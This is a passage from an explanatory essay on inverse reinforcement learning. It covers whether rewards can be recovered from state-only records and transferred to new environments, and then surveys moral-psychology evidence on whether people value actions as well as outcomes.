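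Kang also points out a separate obstacle for Fu and colleagues' method. Its state-only version gives each transition the score g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), where g is the inferred reward and h is a learned potential. At the exact optimum, this score must equal ln π(a|s), which does not depend on s'. If taking sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, the scores for its two outcomes can match only if h(M) = h(N). Paying, taking and waiting then all have the same score, so the method can exactly represent only someone who chooses each a third of the time. Replacing h(s') with its expected value removes this obstacle, but the environment must still satisfy the completeness condition.

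### When the record contains no actions

Many records, such as the clinic's weekly notes on who has their medicine, show the states people ended up in but not the actions they took. Two methods fit a state-only reward to such records.

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) looks for a reward under which a simulated soft-optimal agent spends the same share of its time in each state as the expert. The method repeatedly trains the agent on a trial reward, compares its visits with the expert's, and adjusts the reward to favour trajectories through states that the agent visits too rarely. If only a sample of the expert's states is available, the method makes the comparison using a classifier trained to tell the expert's states from the agent's. The method can also work without a real expert. In one experiment, Ni and colleagues specified by hand how the fingertip of a simulated robot arm should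 be distributed around one or two goals, and the method found a reward and a policy to match.

Ni and colleagues state that their method recovers a true state-only reward up to a constant. They base this claim on Fu and colleagues' theorem, so it needs the same corrections. For example, if day and night always alternate, the states an expert visits cannot reveal which one the expert prefers.

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, choose the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. They adjust the reward's parameters in the direction of the expert's discounted total, Σ γᵗ∇r(sₜ,aₜ), minus the agent's, where ∇r is the reward's gradient with respect to those parameters. If the reward depends only on states, aₜ disappears from both totals, so the observer gets the same reward whether or not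 the record includes actions.

A state-only reward works nearly as well as a state-action reward when the aim is to reproduce a skill. Zeng and colleagues trained simulated robots from a single demonstration, once with each kind of reward. The state-only version scored higher on two of the five tasks and slightly lower on the other three. With a four-legged "ant", the state-only version scored 4,675 and the state-action version 4,984. With a humanoid, they scored 5,390 and 5,241.

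More information is lost if the aim is to find out whether someone cares about the means they use. The probability that a person moves from s to s' is Σ π(a|s)P(s'|s,a). If two actions have the same effects, this sum depends only on their combined probability. The following three people therefore leave identical records at the clinic.

| Pays | Takes | Waits | Goes from N to M |
|---|---|---|---|
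| 81% | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 90% |
| 9% | 81% | 10% | 90% |

Fitting a state-only reward gives the middle row's policy for all three people, as it did earlier for the first person. That policy is right for the second person, but it misses the first person's reluctance to steal and the third person's preference for stealing.

With a state-only reward, Zeng and colleagues' reformulated method minimises the gap between the value of the best soft-optimal policy and the value of the expert's policy, where both values include the entropy bonus. The expert's entropy depends on their actions, but it is the same under every candidate reward, so an observer who sees only states can still find the reward that minimises the gap. However, that observer cannot calculate the size of the remaining gap without knowing the expert's entropy. Starting from N, the minimum gap is zero for the second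 person and about 0.36 for the other two. A minimum above zero means that no state-only reward fits, which an observer could discover only with a record of actions.

If a state-only reward reproduces the states a person visits, that is not evidence that the person cares only about states. Zeng and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, their method finds the policy with the most entropy among those that match the expert's discounted feature totals. If there is one feature for each state, recording whether the person is in it, then some state-only reward will reproduce the discounted state visits of anyone who takes every action at least occasionally, whatever their motives.

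The order of visits can contain more information than the totals. If every action in a state leads to a different next state, the observer can work out each action from the state that followed and apply Cao and colleagues' test as before. In the clinic's records, the observer can then distinguish waiting from getting the medicine, but not paying from taking.

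## Using a learned reward where actions have different effects

Engineers often want to learn a reward in one environment and use it in another, where the same actions have different effects. This is the main practical reason to use state-only rewards, because a preference between states can stay correct when the ways of reaching them change.

The person who cares only about having medicine gets a reward of 1 per step in M and 0 in N. Shaping with the value function as the potential turns this into an equivalent state-action reward of −0.9 for waiting and 0 for everything else. If the pharmacy then shuts, paying and taking leave the person in N, but waiting brings a delivery that puts them in M at the next step. The table gives the value of each first action in N, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

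| Reward | Pay or take | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, 1 per step with medicine | 8.1 | 9 |
| Shaped state-action reward | 0 | −0.9 |
| Shaped transition reward | −0.9 | 0 |

An agent with the true reward waits for the delivery, but one with the shaped state-action reward keeps paying or taking at the shut pharmacy forever, because those actions carry no penalty and waiting carries a penalty of 0.9.

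The state-action version fails because its −0.9 for waiting was calculated when waiting left the agent in N. Shaping alone doesn't cause the failure. The bottom row keeps the potentials of 9 in N and 10 in M but recalculates γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for the new next states. Waiting now earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 and paying earns 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, so the agent waits.

An advantage used as a reward always fails in this way. Advantages are never above zero, so an agent's total reward is at most zero, and it gets exactly zero by repeating the actions that were best in the old environment. The old policy is therefore optimal under this reward in every environment, however badly it does there. Log-probabilities used as a reward have the same defect for a soft-optimal agent, because it keeps choosing actions with their old probabilities wherever the actions lead. With this reward, we would expect the person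 who pays 81% of the time to pay just as often when the pharmacy is shut.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues designed their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, to produce rewards that survive such changes. Its classifier, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability that a step came from the expert rather than from the learner:

D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a|s)],

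where π is the learner's current policy and f is the function that serves as the inferred reward. The learner is trained on ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f − ln π(a|s). This is f plus an entropy bonus, so the learner becomes a soft-optimal chooser with f as its reward.

Suppose the expert is the person who pays 81% of the time, takes 9% and waits 10%, and the learner starts by choosing each action a third of the time. If the discriminator is given equal numbers of their choices in N, its best estimate of the probability that a payment came from the expert is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.33), or about 0.71, which makes f equal to ln 0.81. The learner's reward is then 0.89 for paying, −1.31 for taking and −1.20 for waiting, so it learns to pay more often. Once its frequencies match the expert's, D is one half for every action and the discriminator can do no better than guess.

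Left like this, f is the log-probability that fails at the shut pharmacy. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into a reward term g and a shaping term h:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The term g is the part reused in other environments. If the training environment is deterministic, its states are all linked and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum g is the true reward plus a constant and h is the value function plus a constant. This is because f must equal the advantage, r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), and linked states allow only one way to divide that between g and h, up to a constant. Everything that depends on the training environment is then in h. If g could also depend on the action, it could equal the whole advantage, with h at zero.

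Fu and colleagues make the general argument in two theorems. They call a reward *disentangled* if it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transition probabilities being considered. Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward is state-only and that the environment's states are all linked. If the learner then recovers a state-only reward that reproduces the optimal policy in that environment, the recovered reward is disentangled for all transition probabilities. When outcomes are uncertain, linking is not enough, and the theorem needs the corrections described in the previous section. By Theorem 5.2, a converse, any reward that is disentangled for all transition probabilities must be state-only.

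### When the true reward depends on actions

The proof of Theorem 5.2 assumes that the true reward is state-only, so the theorem does not show that values worth learning are state-only. An action-dependent true reward also transfers to every environment if the learner recovers it exactly. For example, an agent with a reward of 1 per step for having medicine, −0.5 for paying and −3 for taking will wait at the shut pharmacy and go back to paying when it reopens.

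Even for a state-only true reward, the theorem is too broad. The shaped transition reward in the table above depends on the next state, but potential shaping preserves the best policy under any transition probabilities. The counterexample in Fu and colleagues' proof is a state-action reward. An agent moves back and forth between a central state and two outer ones, one good and one bad. Moving the rewards from the outer states to the actions that lead there doesn't change the agent's behavior until the two actions swap destinations. The agent then keeps returning to the bad state forever.

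A narrower claim does hold. If a person's reward is state-only, a learned state-action reward that transfers to every environment must be state-only too. In an environment where all actions in state N have the same effects, the person is indifferent between those actions, so the learned reward in N must be the same for all of them. The same argument applies to every other state.

But the same argument applies to the person who gets −0.5 for paying and −3 for taking. If they are a soft-optimal chooser, how often they choose each action in this environment reflects the gap of 2.5 between the two rewards. A learned reward must contain that gap to predict their choices, and a state-only reward can't. Which learned reward transfers to every environment therefore depends on the person, and the theorems give no reason to think that people's rewards are state-only.

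State-only rewards have another practical advantage when a robot's joints differ from the demonstrator's. The robot may have no matching actions, so a reward on actions may not be defined for it, but a reward for reaching the door still is. It can also be unclear whether a reward on an action should carry over. For example, if the −0.5 for paying mostly reflects lost money, it should disappear when the pharmacy is shut and nobody takes the money.

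### Tests in mazes and on a damaged robot

Fu and colleagues first tested transfer on their random tasks with 16 states and four actions by pairing each learned reward with a new transition matrix. The state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random. One would expect this if the state-action reward mostly reproduces the old policy, which has no particular advantage under the new transitions.

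They then tried two simulated control tasks. In the first, a point had to go left around a wall to reach a goal in a small maze, and in the test it had to go right. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and for the test they shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both tasks, they learned a reward in the original environment and used it to train a new policy in the changed one. The table gives average scores over five runs, where higher is better. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) copies behaviour without recovering a reward, and GAN-GCL is a related adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps.

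| What the agent used in the changed environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Adversarial method, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial method, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Policy copied by GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |

With the state-only reward, the point did almost as well in the maze as with the true reward, and the disabled ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, although it scored less than half of what it did with the true reward. With the state-action reward, the point still tried to take its old path, which was now blocked, and scored about the same as the policy learned by GAIL.

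The GAN-GCL row shows that a state-only form isn't enough by itself. Fu and colleagues report that this method performed badly even at learning rewards in the original tasks, so it had little to transfer. The tasks also suit the theory, because reaching a goal and running forwards can largely be described without mentioning actions.

When the environment stayed the same, the state-only version of the adversarial method imitated slightly worse than the state-action version on three tasks and much worse on a fourth, a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah. Its score there was 892, compared with 1,840 for the state-action version. This gap probably came more from the training than from the form of the reward, since with Zeng and colleagues' later method the state-only version scored higher on Half-Cheetah than the state-action version, 4,473 to 4,087.

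Zeng and colleagues also used the disabled-ant test in 2022. Their state-only reward, learned on the healthy ant, scored 188 after transfer, compared with 156 for f-IRL, another state-only method, and 320 for the true reward. They list 130.3 for the adversarial method, the same figure as in the original paper. IQ-Learn, which recovers a reward indirectly from estimated action values, scored −1. Zeng and colleagues say it failed because those values depend on the original environment. The comparison includes only the state-only version of their own method, so it shows progress on the task but doesn't isolate the effect of leaving actions out.

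Whether a state-only reward transfers can also depend on the algorithm that trains the learner. Zhang and colleagues ran the adversarial method with two algorithms: soft actor-critic, which adds an entropy bonus, and proximal policy optimisation, which in their set-up does not. They added harder mazes and an ant with legs twice as long to the tests. Rewards learned with soft actor-critic transferred poorly, while those learned with proximal policy optimisation transferred well. When soft actor-critic used the latter to train a policy in the new environment, the policy did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward.

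Their explanation is less convincing than their results. They derive that soft actor-critic leaves an extra term in the reward, the expected log-probability of the expert's next action, and that this term depends on the old environment. But they define the expert as simply maximising reward. Barring ties, such an expert takes one action with probability one, so the log-probability is zero and the extra term vanishes.

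### Transition rewards in a changed environment

A learned transition reward guarantees very little when the transition probabilities change, because behaviour depends only on the reward's average for each state and action. Skalse and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 4.2. For any true reward, any old and new transition probabilities, and any target number L(s,a) for each state and action, some transition reward matches the true reward's averages in the old environment but averages L(s,a) in the new one wherever the transition probabilities have changed. This reward fits the old behaviour perfectly, so a learner might recover it instead of the true one.

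The pharmacy with the camera shows how this works. Taking fails 20% of the time before the camera goes up and 60% of the time afterwards. Write x for the reward for getting away and y for the reward for being caught. The observer knows only that 0.8x + 0.2y = −3. For the average after the camera to be L, it must also be true that 0.4x + 0.6y = L. The solution is

x = −4.5 − 0.5L and y = 2L + 3.

Every value of L has a solution. If L is −5, the rewards are −2 for getting away and −7 for being caught, as for the person in the earlier example. If L is 20, they are −14.5 and 43. Someone with the second set of rewards behaves like the first person until the camera goes up, and then steals at almost every opportunity. The general proof works the same way, because two different probability distributions over next states always give two independent equations.

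Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that even a slight change in the transition probabilities is enough to lose the guarantee. They illustrate this with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward might give 1 for any step to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any step to the left. Another might give −1 for a step straight right and 2 for each diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, and trying to go left earns an average of −1. If the grid stops being slippery, an agent maximizing the first reward goes right, and an agent maximizing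 the second goes left.

These are worst cases, and the theorems put no limit on the size of the rewards. If the camera raises the chance of being caught only from 20% to 21%, the average can move from −3 to 20 only if the person gets −463 for getting away and 1,837 for being caught. An observer who is confident that the two rewards differ by at most 10 can conclude that the average moves by at most 0.1. The result is more worrying for larger changes. If the camera raises the risk to 60%, the same bound allows the average to move by up to 4.

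Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a change of discount factor. If the data can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, the learned reward may have different best policies from the true reward at the new discount factor, unless actions never affect what happens next. This is because shaping cancels over time only with the discount factor it was built for. A state-only reward known up to a constant avoids this problem too, because adding a constant doesn't change the best policies at any discount factor.

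### Learning state-action rewards that transfer

Theorem 4.2 relies on the reward's dependence on the next state, so it doesn't apply to someone whose true reward is r(s,a). For that form, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an exact requirement for choosers, including soft-optimal ones, who must also keep certain expected quantities, such as the risk of an accident, below set limits. Every reward that fits the behaviour gives the right policy in all environments close to the original, and under every set of limits, if and only if all those rewards equal the true reward up to a constant. In the proof, they find two environments, as close to the original as one likes, such that only rewards equal to the true one up to a constant give the right policy in both.

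Behaviour in one environment can't meet this requirement if the state-action reward is unrestricted and there is more than one state, because each state's value can be chosen freely. It can meet the requirement if the reward is restricted to a formula with few enough weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a rank condition for checking a formula in advance. It requires that zero be the only reward the formula can produce that is also a combination of shaping terms and safety costs.

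In the medicine example, a formula with separate weights for paying, stealing and having medicine, and zero for waiting, fails the check because raising the reward for medicine and lowering the rewards for paying and stealing to match is a form of shaping. A formula with weights only for stealing and having medicine passes. For the person who pays 81% of the time, it gives about 2.54 per step with medicine and −2.20 for stealing. At the shut pharmacy, this reward predicts that they will wait 89% of the time, pay 10% of the time and steal 1% of the time. The prediction depends on the assumption that paying and waiting are equally pleasant apart from their consequences.

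Also watching the person at the shut pharmacy would make this assumption unnecessary, because behavior in a second environment can identify the reward up to a constant under the conditions described earlier. Someone who likes paying for its own sake would keep trying to pay, while someone who wanted the medicine would mostly wait.

Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it matters which environments they come from. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the weight or friction of an object, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. The learner first cycles through the available environments until its estimate of the reward is reliable, then repeatedly picks the one that would add the most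 information about the reward. A second pharmacy with the same rules as the first would add little, because choices there leave the same comparison between paying and waiting unresolved.

Villin and colleagues measure success by how much value an agent loses, in the worst of the available environments, by using the learned reward instead of the true one. This is a weaker requirement than recovering the reward up to a constant, since errors that affect no choice in those environments don't add to the loss. They prove that the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds of demonstrations, and that this rate doesn't depend on the number of available environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

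The guarantee assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, and the observer knows how noisy the expert's choices are. If the assumed noise is wrong, the loss grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the assumed ideal. The guarantee also extends to environments outside the available set, but with an added error that no number of demonstrations within the set can remove.

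## How people judge means as well as ends

A state-only reward may transfer well to new environments, but whether it can describe a person depends on what people care about. Useful evidence would come from cases like the medicine example, where two actions lead to the same result but people treat them differently. In real life, it is hard to keep the result the same. Someone who refuses to steal may be afraid of getting caught, and someone who refuses to lie may mind only what happens to the person who believes the lie. Psychologists and economists have therefore looked for cases where the results are stipulated to be the same, or where the act can't hurt anyone.

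### One death or five

Philosophers invented the best-known cases, the trolley problems. In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Loop is like Switch, except that the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because the body of the worker on the side track stops it. In all three cases, one person dies if the bystander acts and five die otherwise, so a reward that depends only on the number of deaths can't distinguish between them.

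In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) presented the three cases to 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% favoured acting in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

Loop helps show which features of the act matter. In Switch, the one death is a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty. In Loop, the death is the means of saving them, and support is 9 points lower than in Switch. Footbridge also requires force against the victim, and support falls by another 21 points. These differences only roughly separate the effect of using a death as a means from the effect of using force, because many people find it hard to say whether the bystander in Loop intends the death, and because the man on the bridge differs from the worker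 on the track in other ways.

The respondents were volunteers, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. This is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but less so the order, which recurs in 42 countries. A bigger problem is that the cases specify only the number of deaths, so respondents may doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley, or may think about what others would say afterwards. Awad and colleagues found more support for acting in countries where people can easily leave old friends and make new ones, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three cases. They suggest that people who endorse the sacrifice lose others' trust, and that this matters more where friends are hard to replace.

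An outcome-only model could include a lost reputation, since that is a result of the action. But this would not explain why other people think worse of someone who pushes than of someone who pulls a lever.

### Acts that cannot hurt anyone

Another way to separate people's response to an act from their response to its result is to make the act harmless. *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?* (Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which people hit a rubber hand with a hammer or fired an unloaded fake gun at a consenting experimenter. Although the participants knew that no harm could follow, they showed stronger physical signs of aversion than when they watched someone else do the same things, or when they made similar movements with no violent meaning, such as hitting a block of wood. If the thought of an injury were the only cause, watching should have been just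 as unpleasant.

Miller and colleagues then asked whether this kind of aversion is related to moral judgement. They measured how much it would upset people to perform harmless versions of violent acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a retractable stage knife, and to see suffering, such as someone stepping on broken glass. They compared both scores with how wrong the same people thought it was to harm one person to save several others.

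| When people answered the questions about aversion | Participants | Correlation of wrongness with aversion to acts | Correlation of wrongness with aversion to suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before judging the dilemmas | 330 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Two to three years after judging them | 93 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Just before, with one scale per person hidden among other questions | 73 for each scale | 0.49 | 0.15 |

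The correlations of 0.18 and 0.15 are not statistically distinguishable from zero at these sample sizes. This doesn't mean people are indifferent to suffering, because someone suffers in these dilemmas whatever happens. A person who hates suffering therefore has reason both to condemn the harm and to approve of it.

The fifth experiment avoids this problem and comes closest to holding the result fixed. A terminally ill man who wants to die asks someone to kill him. He dies in every case, by one of 23 methods that include a pill, a pillow and a shot to the head. One group of people rated how wrong each method would be, and another rated how much he would suffer. A third group imagined acting out each killing in a film, on a set where harm was impossible, and rated how much that would upset them.

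How wrong people judged a method of killing to be correlated with the victim's suffering (0.68) and with how upsetting the killing was to act out (0.66). Suffering and upset were nearly unrelated to each other (0.13), and together they accounted for 79% of the variation in wrongness between methods. People therefore seem to care about the victim's suffering and, separately, about something in the method that remains when the killing is pretend. That something could still be an outcome that nobody measured. For example, disfiguring the body might make a method both more upsetting to act out and more wrong in people's eyes.

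Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, raises a related doubt about the earlier experiments. ("Deontological" judgements forbid an act even when it would do more good than harm.) People who firmly accept a rule against killing might both condemn killing in the dilemmas and dislike miming it on stage. Their acceptance of the rule would then explain the correlation, and the dislike of miming would not cause the condemnation.

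### Lying for the same money

In experiments with money, people act instead of giving opinions. Gneezy designed a game for *Deception* (2005) with two ways to divide some money between two players. Only the first player knows what the options are. The first player tells the second which option will earn the second player more, and the second player then picks one. Most second players follow the advice, so the first player can usually get the larger share by lying.

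Gneezy also had other people choose between the same divisions without sending a message or telling a lie. Their choice took effect 80% of the time, which is about how often the second player followed the advice in the first game. The two games therefore offered nearly the same chances of the same payments.

| Gain from the selfish option | Loss to the other player | Chose it openly | Lied to get it |
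|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 66% | 36% |
| $1 | $10 | 42% | 17% |
| $10 | $10 | 90% | 52% |

People cared about results, since they were less selfish when the other player had more to lose. But in every row, many who would apparently take the money openly wouldn't lie to get it.

The rule for soft-optimal choosers gives a rough estimate of how averse people are to lying. If the payments are worth the same in both games and choices are equally noisy, subtracting the log-odds of lying from the log-odds of choosing openly cancels the value of the payments. For the first row this gives ln(0.66/0.34) − ln(0.36/0.64), or about 1.2, in units of the noise. The other rows give 1.3 and 2.1. A state-action reward with a fixed penalty for lying predicts the same number in every row. Each percentage comes from fewer than a hundred people, so chance could explain why the last number is higher.

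Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in a paper also called *Deception*, think a fixed penalty for lying is the wrong explanation. In their theory, people feel guilty about leaving someone with less than that person expected, which can explain why people lie mostly when they gain a lot or the other player loses little. This guilt depends on the other person's disappointment, which is a result of the lie. Gneezy's two games have the same payments but differ in what the second player has been led to expect, so a reward on states detailed enough to include those expectations might explain the table without a penalty for lying itself.

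A harder test is whether people avoid lies that would benefit everyone. *Who never tells a lie?* reports a game in which both players earn more if the second one guesses a die roll wrongly. A substantial share of first players told the truth about the roll anyway, but most of them said, when asked, that they had expected their partner not to believe them. They may therefore have told the truth in order to mislead, rather than because they objected to lying itself. Two further experiments designed to detect a pure aversion to lying found no evidence of it.

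Evidence from a different kind of task gives more support for a penalty on the act itself. In the usual version, a person rolls a die in private and earns more by reporting a higher number, so there is no partner to disappoint. *Preferences for Truth-telling*, which combines data from 90 studies, concludes that people lie surprisingly little, mainly because they prefer to be honest and to be seen as honest. The first preference is about the act, while the second is about what other people believe, which an outcome-only model could include.

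If the preference for honesty were a fixed penalty on lying, more people should lie as the money increases. *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026) tested this with a die-roll task in a broad online sample from the United Kingdom and found that changing the stakes made little difference to lying. Either the penalty grows with the sum, or few people are close enough to indifferent for the sums on offer to change their choice. In both cases, a reward function that assigns a single number to "lie" would predict badly when the stakes change.

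No single experiment in this field deserves much weight. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš analysed 286 test results from 99 articles and found signs that many studies had gone unreported and that many published findings would not replicate.

### Values for actions and values for outcomes

The psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed in 2013 that people assign value in two ways, which conflict in the trolley problems. One is to assign value to outcomes and choose whatever leads to the best ones. The other is to assign value directly to actions, such as pushing someone. Cushman identified these with *model-based* and *model-free* learning, respectively, which computer scientists had already described.

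A model-based learner keeps a record of what each action leads to. When it has to choose, it works out the action values from the transition probabilities and the rewards. A model-free learner keeps no such record. It stores one number for each action in each state and corrects the number after every experience:

new Q(s,a) = old Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',b) − old Q(s,a)],

where r is the reward just received, the maximum runs over the actions b available in the next state s', and α, the learning rate, is between 0 and 1. The bracket is the *prediction error*, the difference between how well things turned out and how well the stored number predicted they would. The stored number is called a *cached* value. The transition probabilities appear nowhere in the formula, although they affect the result through what the learner happens to experience.

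Caching makes choices quick but inflexible. Ayars describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever for food. Rats with brain damage that prevented model-based control still pressed it after eating until they no longer wanted any food. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, gives the human example of someone who is going down to the cellar to replace a dead light bulb and still flips the light switch, because doing so there has always been worthwhile.

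On Cushman's account, something similar happens in Footbridge. Pushing people has a negative cached value because it has usually ended badly, with a hurt victim or a punishment, whereas flipping switches has not. A person who plans ahead sees that acting saves four lives overall in both cases, but in Footbridge the cached value of pushing weighs against acting, and that value doesn't depend on what happens to the five workers.

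The account also covers the difference between means and side effects. Cushman suggests that choosing a subgoal can itself be an action with a cached value. The plan in Footbridge requires a person to adopt the subgoal of harming someone, and adopting that subgoal has usually gone badly in the past. In Switch, the subgoal is only to divert a trolley.

### Does bad experience explain moral judgement?

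Ayars objects that people dislike many actions without thinking them wrong. Someone who has lived through an armed robbery in a café may never want to enter one again, but won't disapprove of the customers inside. People also don't condemn the harmless stabbings on an imaginary stage, even though these upset them so much. Ayars concludes that condemnation requires more than aversion, probably recognizing that an act breaks a rule. Aversion might then add force to the rule. This hybrid view keeps a role for cached values but gives up much of the simplicity that made Cushman's proposal attractive.

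Ayars also argues that the predicted effects of experience are hard to find. If the judgement comes from a person's history with pushing, people with different histories should judge differently. Boys fight more than girls and see more violence on screens, yet in an online study of 8,778 people, men were slightly *more* willing than women to accept the sacrifice in dilemmas like Footbridge. Children also condemn pushing by the age of three, which leaves little time for learning. But the theory doesn't predict judgements from exposure alone, because cached values depend on how the experiences ended. A boy whose play-fights mostly ended in laughter might have a less negative value for pushing than a girl who was scolded for it once.

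Part of this objection is out of date. Ayars relied on studies that found little variation between cultures and about 90% agreement that pushing is wrong. Awad and colleagues later found large differences between countries, and they cite evidence that acceptance of pushing has risen over recent decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. Judgements about Footbridge therefore do vary, as we would expect from a theory of learning, but we still lack evidence that they vary with people's experience of pushing.

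A further prediction is that unusual ways of doing harm should seem less wrong than familiar ones, because they have no history of bad outcomes. Ayars cites an experiment in which people were just as likely to condemn pushing the man with a long pole as pushing him by hand. But Miller and colleagues mention preliminary work in which people's blood pressure rose more when they were about to pull a gun's trigger in the ordinary way than when they were about to use a string. Both findings can be right if familiarity affects how an act feels more than whether people condemn it, which would support Ayars's distinction between feeling and condemnation.

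The explanation of side effects is the weakest part of the proposal. Ayars points out that Cushman compares harming someone with diverting a trolley, when the relevant comparison is between harming someone as a means and knowingly harming someone as a side effect. The victim is hurt in both cases, so past victims should have been equally distressed. Parents and teachers don't usually excuse side effects either. A child who pulls a toy from a shelf, knowing that everything else will fall off and break, gets into trouble. To support the proposal, an experiment would have to show that cached values attach to people's goals but not to side effects they foresee. Cushman and a colleague showed in 2015 that habits can attach to goals, but the goal in their tasks was also a foreseen effect, so the result doesn't distinguish goals from foreseen effects.

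Railton doubts that the reluctance to push is a habit. He gave his ethics students cases he had invented in which physical force does not determine the verdict. In Bus, pushing a large man onto a suicide bomber kills them both but saves five passengers. In Beckon, a friendly gesture lures a man onto the track, where his body stops the trolley. In Wave, almost the same gesture gets five workers out of the way, but a sixth man sees it and steps into the trolley's path. Railton also asked the students whether they would trust a friend less for having acted.

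| Case | What the person does | Should act | Would trust a friend less for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Pushes a lever | 85% | 18% |
| Wave | Gestures | 87% | 13% |
| Bus | Pushes a man | 70% | 20% |
| Footbridge | Pushes a man | 41% | 78% |
| Beckon | Gestures | 42% | 79% |

The verdicts follow trust in the agent much more closely than the bodily movement. Railton suggests that people quickly imagine the whole scene, including what sort of person could bring themselves to act that way. Someone willing to push the man off the bridge or beckon him to his death seems callous, and studies that Railton cites link a readiness to push with higher scores for psychopathy. This would be model-based judgement, using a model that includes the agent's character as well as the number of deaths.

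These were informal polls of 33 to 45 students, who saw one another's answers, and the cases differ in many ways. Railton presents them as suggestions for experimenters. They still make it hard to believe that a cached value for the physical act of pushing explains Footbridge, because most students accept the same act in Bus. A defender of Cushman could reply that cached values depend on the situation and can attach to abstract actions such as "lure someone to their death". But the more abstract the action, the less the explanation depends on what people have done before.

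### A stored value is not a reward

Ayars writes that actions with a high cached value become intrinsically rewarding. That is reasonable in everyday language, since the person is drawn to the action without thinking of any result, but it would be a mistake in inverse reinforcement learning. An intrinsic reward, r(s,a), is what the action is worth to the person apart from anything that follows. A cached value is an action value, Q(s,a), which summarises what followed the action in the past. The rat that keeps pressing the lever after a full meal no longer wants food, but it learned to press because pressing brought food.

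Two people in the pharmacy can illustrate the difference. As before, the medicine is worth 9 to someone who is about to get it. The first person gets a reward of −0.5 for paying and −3 for taking, because they mind stealing. The second gets −0.5 for either, but grew up in a town where every theft brought a punishment worth a further −2.5. The second person's cached value for taking is therefore −0.5 − 2.5 + 9 = 6, the same as the first person's action value. Both value paying at 8.5.

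Now suppose that nobody punishes theft any more, but the second person still acts on the cached value. With a noise scale of 1, both people pay about 12 times as often as they take. Paying and taking now have the same effects, so an observer who applies the rule for such actions will conclude that each person gets 2.5 more reward from paying than from taking. This is true only of the first person. The rule assumes that people calculate action values from the current transition probabilities, but the second person's habit reflects the old ones.

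Telling people that the usual harm can't occur is a useful test, but it separates only some of the explanations. If someone avoids theft because they calculate that they will be punished, learning that they won't be should change their behaviour at once. If it doesn't, they may have either a habit or an intrinsic reward. The experiments with fake guns and stage knives, which are tests of this sort, show that calculated consequences can't fully explain people's aversion, but not whether the rest comes from a memory of past harm or a dislike of the act itself.

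Letting people repeat the act without harm could distinguish these two. Each unpunished theft gives the second person a total of 8.5, when the cached value predicted 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, each theft closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the cached value and 8.5.

| Unpunished thefts so far | Gap for the person with the habit | Pays how many times as often as takes | Gap for the person who minds stealing |
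|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The first person's prediction error is always zero, because stealing is exactly as unpleasant as they expected. Similarly, if people in the laboratory fired the fake gun a hundred times and their aversion stayed the same, a cached value would be a poor explanation. If the aversion faded, the result would be less clear, because tastes can also change with practice. People might also learn only that guns are safe in laboratories, and keep their old value for guns everywhere else.

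Habits of avoidance can last a long time outside the laboratory, because they prevent the experiences that would correct them. Even if the second person never waits, they will need about 68 prescriptions, on average, to commit those first ten thefts. This helps to answer an objection from Railton, who finds it puzzling that philosophers who have thought about Footbridge for years still feel that pushing is wrong, when a cached value ought to wear off, as the habit of flipping a dead light switch does. The switch habit wears off because people keep flipping the switch and finding that nothing happens, but philosophers have no similar experience of pushing someone off a bridge and finding that it turns out well.

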